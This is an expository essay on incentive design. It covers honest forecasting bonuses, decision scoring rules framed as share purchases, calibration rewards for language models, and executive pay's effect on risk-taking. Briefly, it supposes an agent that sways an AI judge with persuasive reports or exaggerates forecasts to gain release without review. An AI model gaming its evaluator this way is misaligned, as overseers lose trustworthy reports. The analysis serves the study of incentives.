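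An executive who cuts research to meet an earnings forecast may still be serving current shareholders better than one who refuses. If investors assume that any healthy company can find an extra cent or two of earnings, they will take a one-cent miss as a sign that the company has nothing left in reserve, and its share price will fall. Graham and colleagues accept that executives may be making the best choice available given how the market reacts. Investors as a group would still be better off if companies stopped giving up valuable projects to signal that they are healthy.

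The market's reaction can also change. Graham and colleagues cite work by Koh, Matsumoto and Rajgopal, who found that the share-price premium for exactly meeting the consensus disappeared after the Enron scandal.

### Paying for the forecast and the result together

A company that needs honest forecasts and good results can put both into one formula. In 1978 Jacob Gonik described such a plan for IBM's sales force in Brazil in the *Harvard Business Review*. The company sets each salesperson an objective, O. The salesperson submits a forecast, F, and then achieves actual sales, A. The bonus, in points, is

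120 × A/O − 60 × |A − F|/O.

The first term pays for sales, and the second takes points away for a forecast that is wrong in either direction. With an objective of 100 units, the plan pays:

| Forecast | Actual sales of 50 | Actual sales of 100 | Actual sales of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| 100 | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| 150 | 0 | 90 | 180 |

In each column, the accurate forecast earns the most. A salesperson who expects to sell 100 units and forecasts 50 to look good gets 90 points instead of 120. In each row, the bonus rises with sales, so a salesperson who has already reached the forecast still gains by selling more. Under a plan that paid only for accuracy, someone who had forecast 100 would stop selling at 100 units.

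Martin Weitzman analysed a more general version in 1976, in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*. Soviet planners gave each enterprise a tentative target T and a tentative bonus B, and the manager then proposed a target F. The planners adjusted the bonus to B + β(F − T), so proposing a higher target raised it. The manager then gained α for each unit by which actual output A exceeded F, or lost γ for each unit by which it fell short.

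The scheme rewards honest proposals if the bonus for each unit produced above the proposal (α) is smaller than the bonus for each unit proposed (β), and β is smaller than the penalty for each unit of shortfall (γ). A manager who can produce 100 units but proposes 90 earns only α on each of the last ten, when an honest proposal would have earned β. If the same manager proposes 110, the extra ten units add β each to the bonus, but the shortfall subtracts the larger amount γ for each.

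If output is uncertain, a risk-neutral manager does best by proposing a figure whose probability of proving too high is (β − α)/(γ − α). Gonik's plan is a special case with α, β and γ in the ratio 60 to 120 to 180, which makes the probability one half, so the salesperson should forecast the median. A company that fears shortfalls can raise γ. With values of 60, 120 and 360, the best forecast has only a 20% chance of proving too high.

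Over several years, the incentive to forecast honestly can disappear. Suppose a salesperson forecasts and sells 150 units, earns 180 points, and finds next year's objective raised to 150. The same forecast and sales then earn only 120 points. The salesperson would have earned more in the long run by hiding some of the first year's potential. A company can avoid this only by basing objectives on something other than the salesperson's past results, such as the size of the territory.

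Gonik's formula also still favors predictable outcomes, though less strongly. In the earlier example, the agent chose between a wide launch, with sales of $2 million or $6 million, and a narrow one, with sales of $0.9 million or $1.1 million. With an objective of $4 million, the wide launch earns 90 points on average and the narrow one 28.5, so the agent now correctly chooses the wide launch. But a third plan with certain sales of $3.2 million would earn 96 points, and the agent would choose it over the wide launch, costing the company $0.8 million in average sales. Because of the error term, the agent will give up as much as half a dollar of average sales to reduce the average forecasting error by a dollar.

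### Forecasting one's own work

The scoring rules that Bacon and colleagues designed for software workers can remove even this preference. For the payroll program that takes either 20 or 40 days at full speed, one such rule, with x̂ as the forecast and x′ as the actual time in days, is

−100x′ + 2x′x̂ − x̂².

A worker who forecasts 30 days and delivers as soon as the program is ready scores −2,100 on average. A worker who forecasts 40 days and always waits until day 40 scores −2,400, so waiting no longer earns the higher score.

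An honest worker's expected score under this rule depends only on the average completion time, because the worker forecasts an average and the rule's first term is linear. A method that always takes 31 days would score −2,139, so the worker prefers the less predictable method that averages 30. A company that also cares about variance, perhaps because customers need a firm date, would have to change the formula.

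In many firms, a manager makes the forecast using what the worker reveals. Bacon and colleagues show how sensible-looking rewards fail in that case. Suppose the manager earns a fixed sum minus the squared forecast error, and the worker earns 2x̂ − x′, where x̂ is the forecast completion time and x′ is the actual time. The worker gains by finishing quickly, but also gains from a longer forecast and so may hide signs that the work will go quickly. The two can do better still if they agree on a long forecast and the worker slows down to match it.

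To prevent this, Bacon and colleagues score both people by rules that make the true average the best forecast. Neither the worker's score nor the sum of the two scores may rise when the task takes longer. Under these rules, the worker gains by sharing information and the pair can't gain by colluding.

They also let the worker split a task into parts and forecast each one separately. Workers in their model are more inclined to do this when the parts' completion times are positively correlated. For example, if the first module of the payroll program takes longer than expected, the later ones probably will too, so the worker can adjust those forecasts.

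The rules depend on Bacon and colleagues' assumption that a worker cannot pass off an incomplete task as finished. That assumption often fails for software. A worker who earns more for each day saved could deliver a payroll program on day 15 that miscalculates overtime, and the formula would reward the early delivery until someone found the mistake.

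## Paying the agent a share of the result

Bacon and colleagues designed a scoring rule for software workers that rewards accurate forecasts without rewarding delay. Oesterheld and Conitzer studied the general case, in which an agent recommends an action and forecasts its result. They found that every pay formula that works in this case amounts to giving or selling the agent shares in the principal's project.

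### The set-up

The principal has to choose one action from a list and wants the highest expected value. It asks the agent to recommend an action and forecast its outcome. The principal follows the recommendation, observes the outcome and pays the agent by a formula fixed in advance, called a decision scoring rule. The formula can use only the forecast and the outcome, because nobody finds out what the other actions would have led to.

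A decision scoring rule is proper if the agent expects to earn at least as much by recommending the best action and forecasting its result honestly as it would by reporting anything else. A flat fee is proper by this definition, since the agent earns the same whatever it reports. To be useful, a rule must also reward the agent for good recommendations and honest forecasts.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes the simplest useful rule. A company choosing between solar and wind energy offers one expert a percentage of its resulting profit. Suppose solar has a two-thirds chance of making a profit, wind has a two-fifths chance, and the possible profits are the same size. The expert can then expect to earn more by recommending solar. But the percentage stays the same whether the expert forecasts a two-thirds chance or a 99%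 chance, so the company has no particular reason to trust the forecast.

### Why only the expected value can count

The company can't fix this by rewarding the accuracy of the whole forecast, because Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a proper rule can strictly reward accuracy only about the expected value.

Suppose one plan is certain to yield 5, and another yields 0 or 10 with equal chance. Both are worth 5 on average. If an honest forecast of the certain plan earned the agent even slightly more, the agent would still recommend that plan after the other's odds improved enough to make it worth, say, 5.01, because a tiny change in the odds changes the agent's expected pay only slightly. A proper rule must therefore pay the same, on average, for honest forecasts of any two plans with the same expected value. Call this amount V.

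Now suppose the plan is certain to yield 5, but the agent forecasts 0, 5 and 10 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. If the plan really had those odds, the forecast would earn V. Those odds are an even mixture of the certain plan and the coin toss, so V is the average of what this forecast earns on each. Neither amount can exceed V, because the rule is proper and an honest forecast of either plan earns V. Both amounts must therefore equal V, so the agent loses nothing by describing a certain result as uncertain.

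If there are only two possible outcomes, the principal gives up nothing, because the expected value then determines the probability of each.

### Why pay must follow a straight line

The agent can therefore report a single number, the forecast value m, and the principal can base pay on m and the value y that it actually obtains. After a forecast of 5, the certain plan and the coin toss must earn the agent the same on average, so the pay for a result of 5 must be halfway between the pay for 0 and the pay for 10. The same argument applies to other gambles, so the pay for any given forecast must follow a straight line in y. The slope can depend on the forecast, but it can't be negative, or the agent would gain by recommending the worst action.

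Gonik's sales bonus fails this test because an extra sale earns three times as much below the forecast as above it. This difference is why the formula still favoured a predictable plan over a better one. The software rule passes for the payroll program. Once the worker has forecast 30 days, −100x′ + 2x′x̂ − x̂² becomes −40x′ − 900, so each day saved earns 40 points. After a forecast of more than 50 days, however, the coefficient of x′ would be positive, and the worker would earn more by finishing later.

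### Shares on a price schedule

A straight line with a slope that is never negative describes a purchase of shares. The agent pays a price for some number of shares, and each share pays it one unit for every unit of value the principal obtains. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's reading, the principal posts one price schedule for all actions, and the price of the next share never falls as the agent buys more. The agent keeps buying until the next share costs more than it expects a share to pay. The number it buys reveals the value it expects, and owning shares gives it a reason to recommend the best action.

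On a simple schedule, the price of the next small fraction of a share, per whole share, equals the number of shares the agent already has. An agent that forecasts m buys m shares for a total of m²/2, so its pay is

m·y − m²/2.

If the true expected value is v and the agent reports m, its expected payment is v²/2 − (m − v)²/2. Misreporting therefore lowers its expected payment by half the square of the error. An honest agent expects to receive v²/2, which rises with v when v is positive, so it recommends the most valuable action.

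Suppose project A yields 0 or 10 with equal chance and project B yields 4 for certain:

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Average value to the principal | 5 | 4 |
| Shares the agent buys | 5 | 4 |
| Total price of the shares | 12.5 | 8 |
| Average payout from the shares | 25 | 16 |
| Agent's expected pay from shares | 12.5 | 8 |
| Agent's expected pay under a squared-error penalty | −25 | 0 |

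The agent recommends A when it is paid a share of the result, but B when it faces a squared-error penalty, because even the best forecast for A is off by 5 however A turns out.

The share rule still contains a penalty for squared error. Rearranging the formula gives

m·y − m²/2 = y²/2 − (y − m)²/2.

The average of y² is the variance plus the square of the mean, so the first term rewards variance exactly as much as the second term penalises it. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer a predictable project.

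The principal can scale the payments down without changing the incentives. If the values are in millions of dollars and the principal pays a thousandth of each amount, the agent buys 0.5% of project A for $12,500. The agent then makes $37,500 if the project succeeds and loses $12,500 if it fails.

Many other price schedules work. Let F(m) be the expected pay of an agent that honestly forecasts an expected value of m. If the principal has no private information, a decision scoring rule is proper exactly when F is convex and never decreases, and the slope of F is the number of shares. The same theorem holds for ordinary scoring rules, except that they use probability instead of expected value and allow negative slopes. Paying a fixed percentage makes F a straight line, while a curved F also rewards the agent for forecasting the value accurately.

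The curve can encourage the agent to investigate the wrong things. Suppose the best project will yield 6 or 14 with equal probability, and the alternative yields 4. Learning the best project's yield in advance can't change the decision, since both 6 and 14 exceed 4, but under the simple schedule it raises the agent's expected pay from 50 to 58. An agent paid a fixed percentage would gain nothing from learning this and could spend its time looking for a better project.

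If the agent pays for its own research, its percentage also affects how much research it does. An agent with a 5% share would not spend $100,000 on research that raises expected profit by $1 million, because it would receive only $50,000 of the gain. *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, looks for the contract that minimizes the principal's worst-case loss when the principal doesn't know what the research costs or could reveal. This loss is the shortfall from what the principal would get if it controlled the research itself. With n agents, the best contract gives each of them 1/(n + 1) of the profit, so a single agent gets half. That is a very large share for advice, and a principal that knows research is cheap can offer much less.

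### Confidence rewards as shares

A few lines of algebra show that the rewards for confident answers in language models are also share purchases. Let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be the model's stated confidence. Because y² equals y, correctness plus the Brier score is

y − (c − y)² = 2cy − c².

The model pays c² for 2c shares in its own answer. As c rises from 0 to 1, so does the price of the next share, and the model stops buying when that price equals its chance of being right.

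The Brier score alone is

−(c − y)² = (2c − 1)y − c².

The number of shares is now 2c − 1, which is negative whenever the confidence c is below one half. A negative holding is a bet against success. At zero confidence the model holds −1 share, so it loses a point if its answer is correct.

If the Brier score has a weight of k and a correct answer earns one point, the model holds 1 − k + 2kc shares. Under the logarithmic rule with k = 1, it holds 1 + ln(c/(1 − c)):

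| Reward | Shares at 0% confidence | At 25% | At 50% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Correctness plus Brier, k = 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Correctness plus Brier, k = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Correctness plus Brier, k = 4 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score, k = 1 | No lower limit | −0.10 | 1 | No upper limit |

The condition Damani and colleagues derived for a safe reward is that the model never holds a negative number of shares. The Brier reward with k = 1 only just meets this condition, because the model holds no shares when its confidence is zero. With k = 1/3, the model always holds at least two-thirds of a share.

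### Why several experts cannot bet against the project

In a prediction market, traders can help correct an overpriced share by selling it short, which means selling a share they don't own and profiting if its value falls. But when the forecasts guide a decision about a project, a short-seller may be able to profit by giving bad advice that makes the project fail. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that an expert whose report could still change the decision must not be able to profit from the project's failure.

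Suppose experts report in turn, and each earns the score of its own report minus the score of the previous one. Many automated prediction markets work this way. Under the simple price schedule, if the previous forecast was 5, an expert that forecasts m earns

(m·y − m²/2) − (5y − 12.5).

An expert that forecasts less than 5 now holds a negative number of shares. Suppose it learns that the best project is worth 3 and that another project is worthless. It earns 2 on average if it recommends the best project and forecasts 3, but 12.5 if it recommends the worthless project and forecasts 0.

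The principal can avoid this by giving each expert a separate holding of shares that never falls below zero. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's schemes, the experts submit their evidence and recommendations, and the principal follows the majority and rewards each expert under its own share rule. No expert then gains by lying if the others are honest.

This scheme can't pay experts according to how much they change the principal's mind. An expert's expected pay must be the same whether their news overturns the decision or changes nothing, if the project's expected value is the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest estimating how useful an expert's information will be before hearing it, and basing the number of shares on that estimate.

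An expert that can't affect the decision doesn't need to be paid a share of the result. In one example, the first expert sometimes knows the best action, and the principal always follows its recommendation when it gives one. The principal can then pay a second expert by the Brier rule to forecast the result, because that forecast comes too late to change the choice.

### What the scheme assumes

The principal must be able to measure the value it obtains, and the agent must be unable to influence the measurement. Hudson's objection that values are hard to specify applies to the first requirement. The second fails if, for example, a company asks a language model to judge whether a project succeeded, and the model reads the agent's own report before deciding. The agent can then raise its pay by writing persuasively. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, proves that this kind of influence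 weakens the incentive to be truthful by at most 2Lε, where ε measures how far the agent's report can shift the evaluation and L measures how strongly pay depends on the evaluation. Raising the agent's pay doesn't solve the problem, because it also raises the reward for swaying the judge.

Some aims don't fit the scheme even if the principal can measure them. Chen and colleagues prove that the principal can elicit its preferred action only if its preferences have a convex representation, which roughly means that it never prefers a random mixture of two actions to both of them. A principal that maximises expected value meets this condition, but a sports league that wants evenly matched games doesn't, because it prefers a 50% chance of a home win to a certain win for either side. An honest agent's expected pay is convex in the probabilities, so it can't be highest at 50%.

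The agent must also care only about its average pay. Its shares in project A either earn 37.5 or lose 12.5, while its shares in B earn 8 for certain, so a sufficiently risk-averse agent would recommend B. Risk aversion can distort the forecast too. In an example from *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026), an analyst believes a project has a 75% chance of success. Under the paper's quadratic rule, an honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25, but a report of 50% pays 75 for certain. Chen and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume the expert is indifferent to risk when the reward is fairly small.

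The principal must also be able to charge the agent for losses. Otherwise, the agent's shares work like an option and encourage gambling. Suppose the lowest possible pay is zero, and a third project has a 20% chance of yielding 20 and otherwise yields nothing. This project is worth 4 on average, less than A. But by recommending it and forecasting 20, the agent earns 200 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, an average of 40. The most the agent can earn from A is 25, by forecasting 10.

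A large enough fixed fee would cover the agent's losses without changing its incentives. If no forecast can exceed 20 and no project can lose money, the fee would have to be 200, which is 16 times what an honest agent expects to earn from A's shares. The principal could instead give the agent a fixed percentage of the result at no charge. The agent would then lose money only if the project did, but the principal would no longer reward an accurate value forecast.

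Finally, the agent must have no other stake in the decision. The payroll agent, for example, could exaggerate its forecast to gain the freedom to release code without review. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that the principal can correct for such exaggeration by requiring a higher forecast. Suppose approval is worth 0.04 Brier points to the agent, and the principal wants to approve plans with at least a 60% chance of success. Exaggerating from 60% to 80% lowers the agent's expected score by exactly 0.04 points, so the principal should approve only forecasts of 80% or more. It will then approve the right plans, although many of the forecasts will be too high. To set the threshold, the principal has to know how much the agent values approval.

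### What the principal does not learn

A share rule gives the agent no strict incentive to report the chance of disaster, or anything else about the outcome beyond its expected value. Suppose one plan for the payroll program is certain to gain $5 million, and another has a 99% chance of gaining $6 million and a 1% chance of losing $94 million. Both are worth $5 million on average, so the agent expects to earn the same from either. If the chance of disaster were 2%, the risky plan would be worth only $4 million on average, and the agent would recommend the safe one. Its recommendation therefore takes the chance of disaster into account, as long as the company charges it for its share of the full loss.

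But the company may also want to know the chance of disaster so that it can buy insurance or keep cash in reserve. The agent's pay depends only on the average it forecasts, so it earns the same whether it reports the 1% risk or a risk of one in a million, as long as the rest of the forecast keeps the average at $5 million. The agent therefore has no reason to work out the risk, though it has no reason to lie about it either. The company could fine the agent when something it called impossible happens, but the agent could avoid the fine by giving every disaster a tiny probability.

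Oesterheld and Conitzer's rules can safely include an ordinary Brier score for facts the principal will learn before it acts, such as the results of a customer survey, because the recommendation can't change those facts. They also point out that their proof doesn't cover an agent that uses a second score only to break ties. This agent would first maximise the value of its shares and then, among equally good recommendations, try to forecast the whole distribution accurately.

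A principal can approximate this by adding a small accuracy reward to the share rule and accepting a small distortion. For example, the principal could give a weight of 0.1 to the version of the Brier rule that pays 1 for an honest forecast of a certain result and 0.5 for an honest forecast of a coin toss. The agent would then choose a certain project over project A only if it was worth more than about 4.99, so the principal would lose at most about 0.01 on average. But an accuracy reward this small might not make the agent forecast rare disasters carefully. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) call Oesterheld and Conitzer's approach a partial workaround for the problem of a single agent whose forecasts guide a decision.

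## How the shape of pay changes appetite for risk

Most managers are risk-averse, so paying them a share of the result can lead them to turn down good projects. Options and pensions change this because their payouts are not proportional to the result.

### Why a share can make a manager too cautious

Suppose a firm with no debt is certain to be worth $100 million if it carries on as before. A new project would leave it worth either $60 million or $150 million, with equal probability, for an average of $105 million. The manager's only wealth is a 1% stake in the firm, which would be worth $1 million without the project and either $600,000 or $1.5 million with it.

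If the manager has logarithmic utility, they choose the option with the highest average logarithm of wealth, and doubling their wealth is exactly as good as halving it is bad. With wealth in millions, the sure option scores ln 1 = 0 and the project scores ½ ln 0.6 + ½ ln 1.5, or about −0.05, so the manager refuses the project. They would accept it only if the good outcome exceeded $167 million.

An outside investor with the same utility function and the same $1 million could spread it over 100 such firms. If every firm takes on its project and the projects succeed or fail independently, the investor ends up with $1.05 million on average and has about a 14% chance of losing money. The investor therefore wants every manager to accept the project that this manager refuses.

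Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, point out that managers who put all their wealth into one firm bear more risk than they need to. They cite a finding that splitting money equally among 40 randomly chosen New York shares removes about 55% of the risk. The manager in the example would accept the project if they had more than $1 million in safe assets elsewhere, so a manager's willingness to take risks depends on how much of their wealth is tied to the firm.

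Managers also have only one job at a time. *Risk Reduction as a Managerial Motive for Conglomerate Mergers* (Amihud and Lev, 1981) argues that managers buy unrelated businesses partly to reduce the risk of losing their jobs and reputations. A merger can also protect a manager's shareholding. If the firm merged with another that had an identical but independent project, and the manager received 0.5% of the combined firm, the two projects together would be worth as much to the manager as a certain $998,000, compared with $949,000 for the single project. Shareholders gain nothing from this diversification, because they can buy shares in both firms themselves.

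Firms can also hedge, or buy contracts that offset a risk. According to Doukas and Mandal, Smith and Stulz argued that risk-averse managers act conservatively under straight-line pay and take more risk under convex pay. If the firm had already started the project, the manager with a 1% share would spend up to about $10 million of the firm's money to lock in the average result.

### How an option reverses the decision

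Now suppose the firm replaces the manager's share with a salary of $1 million and an option on 1% of the firm's value above $100 million. The manager receives $1 million without the project, and $1 million or $1.5 million with it. The project can no longer reduce the manager's pay, so the manager accepts it.

The manager would also accept a worse project. If the bad outcome were $40 million instead of $60 million, the firm's average value would fall to $95 million, but the manager's pay would not change. The manager would also refuse a free hedge that locked in $105 million, because with the hedge the option would pay a guaranteed $50,000 instead of a 50% chance of $500,000.

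The salary explains part of the change. With a $1 million salary and the original 1% share, the manager would be indifferent to the original project and would refuse the worse one. The option makes both projects attractive because it removes the manager's share of the loss.

But this works only if the salary is safe. If failure would force the manager into a job that paid less than two-thirds as much, the manager would again refuse both projects, despite the option.

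In *Options in Compensation*, Flor, Frimor and Munk (2011) find that the best contract in their model rewards both bad and good outcomes, so that managers are willing to invest in risky projects. If a firm can't reward bad outcomes, options do nearly as well and shares don't, though options may lead managers to take too much risk. Dittmann, Yu and Zhang (2017), in *How Important Are Risk-Taking Incentives in Executive Compensation?*, find something similar using a model fitted to data on 1,707 chief executives. Their best contract protects the executive from losses after bad outcomes, and pay is convex for middling outcomes and concave for good ones.

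### Delta and vega

Researchers summarise a manager's incentives with two numbers. Delta is the change in the manager's wealth for a given rise in the share price, usually 1%. Vega is the change in the manager's wealth for a given rise in the share price's annual volatility, usually one percentage point.

If both of the project's outcomes were $1 million higher, the 1% share would pay $10,000 more on average. The option would pay $5,000 more on average, because it pays only in the good outcome. These increases are their deltas per $1 million of firm value.

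Vega measures how the average payout changes when the possible outcomes move further apart, here to $50 million and $160 million, while their average stays at $105 million. The share still pays $1.05 million on average, so its vega is zero. The option's average payout rises from $250,000 to $300,000, so its vega is positive.

Neither number measures how much the manager wants to take a risk. Researchers usually calculate them with the Black–Scholes formula, which gives an option's value to an investor who can trade freely. But managers usually cannot sell their options or easily hedge them, as Billings and colleagues (2019) note in *Can Employee Stock Options Contribute to Less Risk-Taking?* A large delta can make a risk-averse manager more cautious, because the manager loses more money when the share price falls. In a model by Nohel, managers who run identical firms and have almost the same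 delta may invest very differently, depending on their risk aversion and how they hold their wealth.

### When options make managers more cautious

An option is in the money when the firm's value is above the threshold. Firms often set the threshold at the share price on the day they grant the option, so a successful firm's older options may be far in the money. These options behave much like shares that the manager bought with borrowed money.

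Suppose the firm has doubled in value since it granted the option, from the threshold of $50 million to $100 million. The table shows how the manager would respond to the original project under different pay packages. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the fifth column gives the guaranteed sum the manager would value as highly as the project.

| Pay package | No project | Project fails | Project succeeds | Certain sum worth as much | Decision |
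|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% share only | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.95 | Refuse |
| Salary and 1% share | 2.00 | 1.60 | 2.50 | 2.00 | Indifferent |
| Salary and 1% option above $100 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.22 | Accept |
| Salary and 1% option above $50 million | 1.50 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.48 | Refuse |
| Salary and 0.5% option above $50 million | 1.25 | 1.05 | 1.50 | 1.25 | Accept |

With a threshold of $50 million, the option no longer protects the manager from any of the project's losses. It also leaves the manager poorer than a 1% share would, so the same swing in pay hurts more. Doubling the option from 0.5% to 1% makes the manager refuse a project they would otherwise have accepted.

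Stephen Ross explained these differences in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness* (2004). He showed that no pay schedule makes every possible manager more willing to take risks. Let f(V) be the manager's pay when the firm is worth V, and let A be the manager's aversion to risk in personal wealth (−u″/u′, where u is the utility function). The manager's aversion to risk in the firm's value is then

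A(f(V)) × f′(V) − f″(V)/f′(V).

The last term is the effect of convexity, which makes the manager more willing to take risks when pay curves upwards. It is zero wherever pay follows a straight line, including above an option's threshold. The slope f′(V) magnifies the manager's exposure, so a larger grant encourages caution. Pay also changes the manager's wealth, and people with logarithmic utility are less averse to a given risk when they are richer. This is why adding a salary made the manager with a 1% share more willing to accept the project.

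Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, studied a risk-averse manager who can adjust risk continuously until the option pays out. The manager's best strategy always leaves the option either far in the money or worthless. As the value of the assets approaches zero, the manager takes ever larger risks, because the option is already nearly worthless. But a manager who is granted more options takes less risk.

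The running example shows why the manager avoids middling results. The manager has a $1 million salary and a 1% option above $100 million. If the manager could take any fair gamble, meaning one that leaves the firm's average value unchanged, the best choice would be a 37% chance of making the firm worth $272 million and a 63% chance of making it worthless. If the firm were already worth more than $272 million, the manager would refuse every fair gamble.

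Carpenter adds in the NYU Stern lecture slides *Managerial Risk Incentives* that when the assets are worth a great deal, the manager takes the same risks as someone with a linear share of profits. This result depends on the manager being unable to hedge the option privately. A manager who could hedge it could in effect sell it, and would then want as much volatility as possible to raise its price.

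The slides also describe Itamar Drechsler's model of a hedge fund manager who earns a fee whenever the fund reaches a new high. The manager is indifferent to risk but loses the job if the fund falls too far. A manager who would be much worse off without the job cuts risk as losses grow, while one with a good alternative gambles. Convex pay can therefore lead to caution even in a manager who is indifferent to risk, if failure ends the chance to earn more later.

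A firm can make managers whose options are far in the money less cautious by letting them cash in early. Brisley shows that such options can make a risk-averse manager reject a good project, and proposes rules for when managers may exercise them. In the example, the manager with the 1% option above $50 million refuses the project, but would accept it after cashing in half the option for $250,000.

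### Pensions and other debt-like pay

A pension or deferred salary is money that the firm owes the manager, which economists call inside debt. If the firm fails, the manager, like the firm's other creditors, may lose some of it. If the firm does very well, the manager still gets only the promised amount.

Suppose the firm owes $100 million in total, including a $1 million pension for the manager, and every creditor shares losses equally. The pension pays $1 million without the project, and either $600,000 or $1 million with it. A manager with only this pension would refuse the project even if success made the firm worth billions. Moving the firm's two possible values apart to $50 million and $160 million reduces the pension's average payout from $800,000 to $750,000, so its vega is negative. This loss cancels the $50,000 gain on the option, because the pension pays 1% of the first $100 million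 and the option pays 1% of everything above it, which together equal a 1% share of a debt-free firm.

Jensen and Meckling explain that debt also, in effect, turns shares into an option, because shareholders receive only what is left after the firm pays its debts. If the firm would be worth $100 million without a project and owes that same amount, its shares are worthless. The bad project, which leaves the firm worth $40 million or $150 million with equal odds, makes the shares worth $25 million on average. It costs the lenders an average of $30 million and reduces the firm's average total value by $5 million. Lenders who foresee this will lend less or charge more, so the owners bear the cost in the end.

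Jensen and Meckling suggested that managers could hold the same fraction of the firm's debt as of its shares. A manager with 1% of each would gain nothing by moving value from lenders to shareholders. They also observed that a salary is partly a form of debt, because the manager may lose it if the firm goes bankrupt. A manager with too much debt-like pay would avoid risks that shareholders want, and Jensen and Meckling named stock options as one remedy.

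Edmans and Liu (2011), in *Inside Debt*, find that giving managers equal fractions of the firm's debt and equity is usually inefficient, because managers generally need a larger share of the equity to work hard. They also argue that inside debt, such as a pension the firm owes its manager, controls risk better than a bonus for keeping the firm solvent, because its payout in bankruptcy depends on how much the firm is still worth. For example, a failing firm might owe $100 million but be worth only $60 million, and have the option of a gamble that would leave it worth either $10 million or $105 million, with equal chance. A manager with a solvency bonus would gamble, because the bonus pays nothing unless the gamble succeeds. If the manager instead held a pension claim to 1% of the debt, it would pay $600,000 without the gamble and $550,000 on average with it, so the manager would refuse.

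A pension has this effect only if the manager could lose it. According to *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Debt Contracts*, firms often leave executives' supplementary pensions unfunded and unsecured, but partly fund and secure the ordinary plans that cover all staff. Executives may also be able to invest other deferred pay in shares or withdraw it before they retire. Such pay gives them much less reason to protect the firm's creditors.

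### Why an option is not a decision scoring rule

Under the decision scoring rules of Oesterheld and Conitzer, pay rises linearly with the outcome, but an option pays only above a threshold. Even a risk-neutral agent paid with an option would therefore recommend the project that yields either $40 million or $150 million over a certain $100 million, because the option pays $250,000 on average with the project and nothing with the certain sum.

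If the agent is risk-averse and the principal knows its utility function, the principal can set pay so that the agent's utility, rather than its pay, is linear in the outcome's value. Liu and Saona credit this method to earlier work by Fang and colleagues. For the manager with logarithmic utility, the firm could set total pay at e^((V − 100)/100) million dollars, where V is the firm's value in millions of dollars. The manager would then accept the project that averages $105 million and refuse the one that averages $95 million. This pay is convex, like an option's payoff, but it keeps falling as the firm loses value. To calculate it, the firm has to know all the manager's other wealth as well as their attitude to risk.

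Fixed payments reveal much less when the agent's risk aversion is unknown. Liu and Saona studied forecasts of two possible outcomes and looked for payment rules that keep agents honest at every degree of risk aversion in their model. Such rules can reveal only which outcome the agent considers more likely, unless the agent is certain of the outcome.

Paying in chances to win a fixed prize avoids the problem. Liu and Saona cite Lambert's result that this method can elicit exact probabilities. It can also correct the manager's choice of project. Suppose the manager wins $1 million with probability V/200, and nothing otherwise. The sure $100 million gives a 50% chance of winning, the good project an average chance of 52.5%, and the bad one 47.5%. Any manager who prefers more money to less would choose correctly, as long as nothing else they own or earn depends on the firm.

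The table shows how each common form of pay should affect a risk-averse manager if the rest of the manager's wealth is safe:

| Type of pay | Payoff shape | Predicted effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Salary that survives failure | Flat | No direct effect, but makes other risks easier to bear |
| Salary that ends with failure | Flat, with a drop at failure | Caution |
| Share in a debt-free firm | Straight line | Caution if it makes up most of the manager's wealth |
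| Share in a heavily indebted firm | Convex | Risk-taking at the lenders' expense |
| Option near or below its threshold | Convex | Risk-taking, including on bad projects |
| Option far in the money | Nearly a straight line | Caution, often more than with a share of equal value |
| Unsecured pension or deferred pay | Concave | Caution, especially when failure is possible |
| Bonus with a hurdle and a cap | Jump at the hurdle, flat above the cap | Risk-taking just below the hurdle, caution near the cap |

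## What studies of executives found about shares, options and risk

In theory, an option can make a manager bolder or more cautious, depending on its size, its threshold and the rest of the manager's wealth. Economists have compared chief executives' pay with the risks their firms take to see which effect is stronger. Most of the better-designed studies find that options encourage risk, though their estimates of how much vary. A good part of the extra risk seems to come from borrowing rather than bolder projects.

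### Boards choose pay to suit the risk

Firms whose chief executives have a high vega tend to have volatile share prices. Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, cite Guay (1999) and many other papers that found this, and explain that the correlation does not show that options cause risk, because boards set pay to suit the firm's business. Suppose a drug developer has many risky projects that its shareholders want, so its board grants options to keep a nervous executive from refusing them. An electric utility has fewer such projects and less need for options. The drug developer's shares would be more volatile than the utility's even if pay had no effect on anyone's decisions.

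*Executive Stock Options, Differential Risk-Taking Incentives, and Firm Value* (Armstrong and Vashishtha, 2012) gives two more explanations. Executives who don't mind risk may prefer firms that pay in options. Growing firms may also use options in place of cash, and such firms are riskier anyway.

Part of the correlation may be arithmetic, because share-price volatility is an input in the usual calculation of vega. Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang point out in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* that a study comparing the two may therefore find a relationship that has nothing to do with executives' behaviour.

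In 2006 Coles, Daniel and Naveen tried to separate cause from effect by jointly estimating how pay affects risk and how risk affects pay. They found that higher vega was associated with more risk. Gormley and colleagues object that the method implausibly assumes that the riskiness of a firm's business environment does not affect which projects it chooses.

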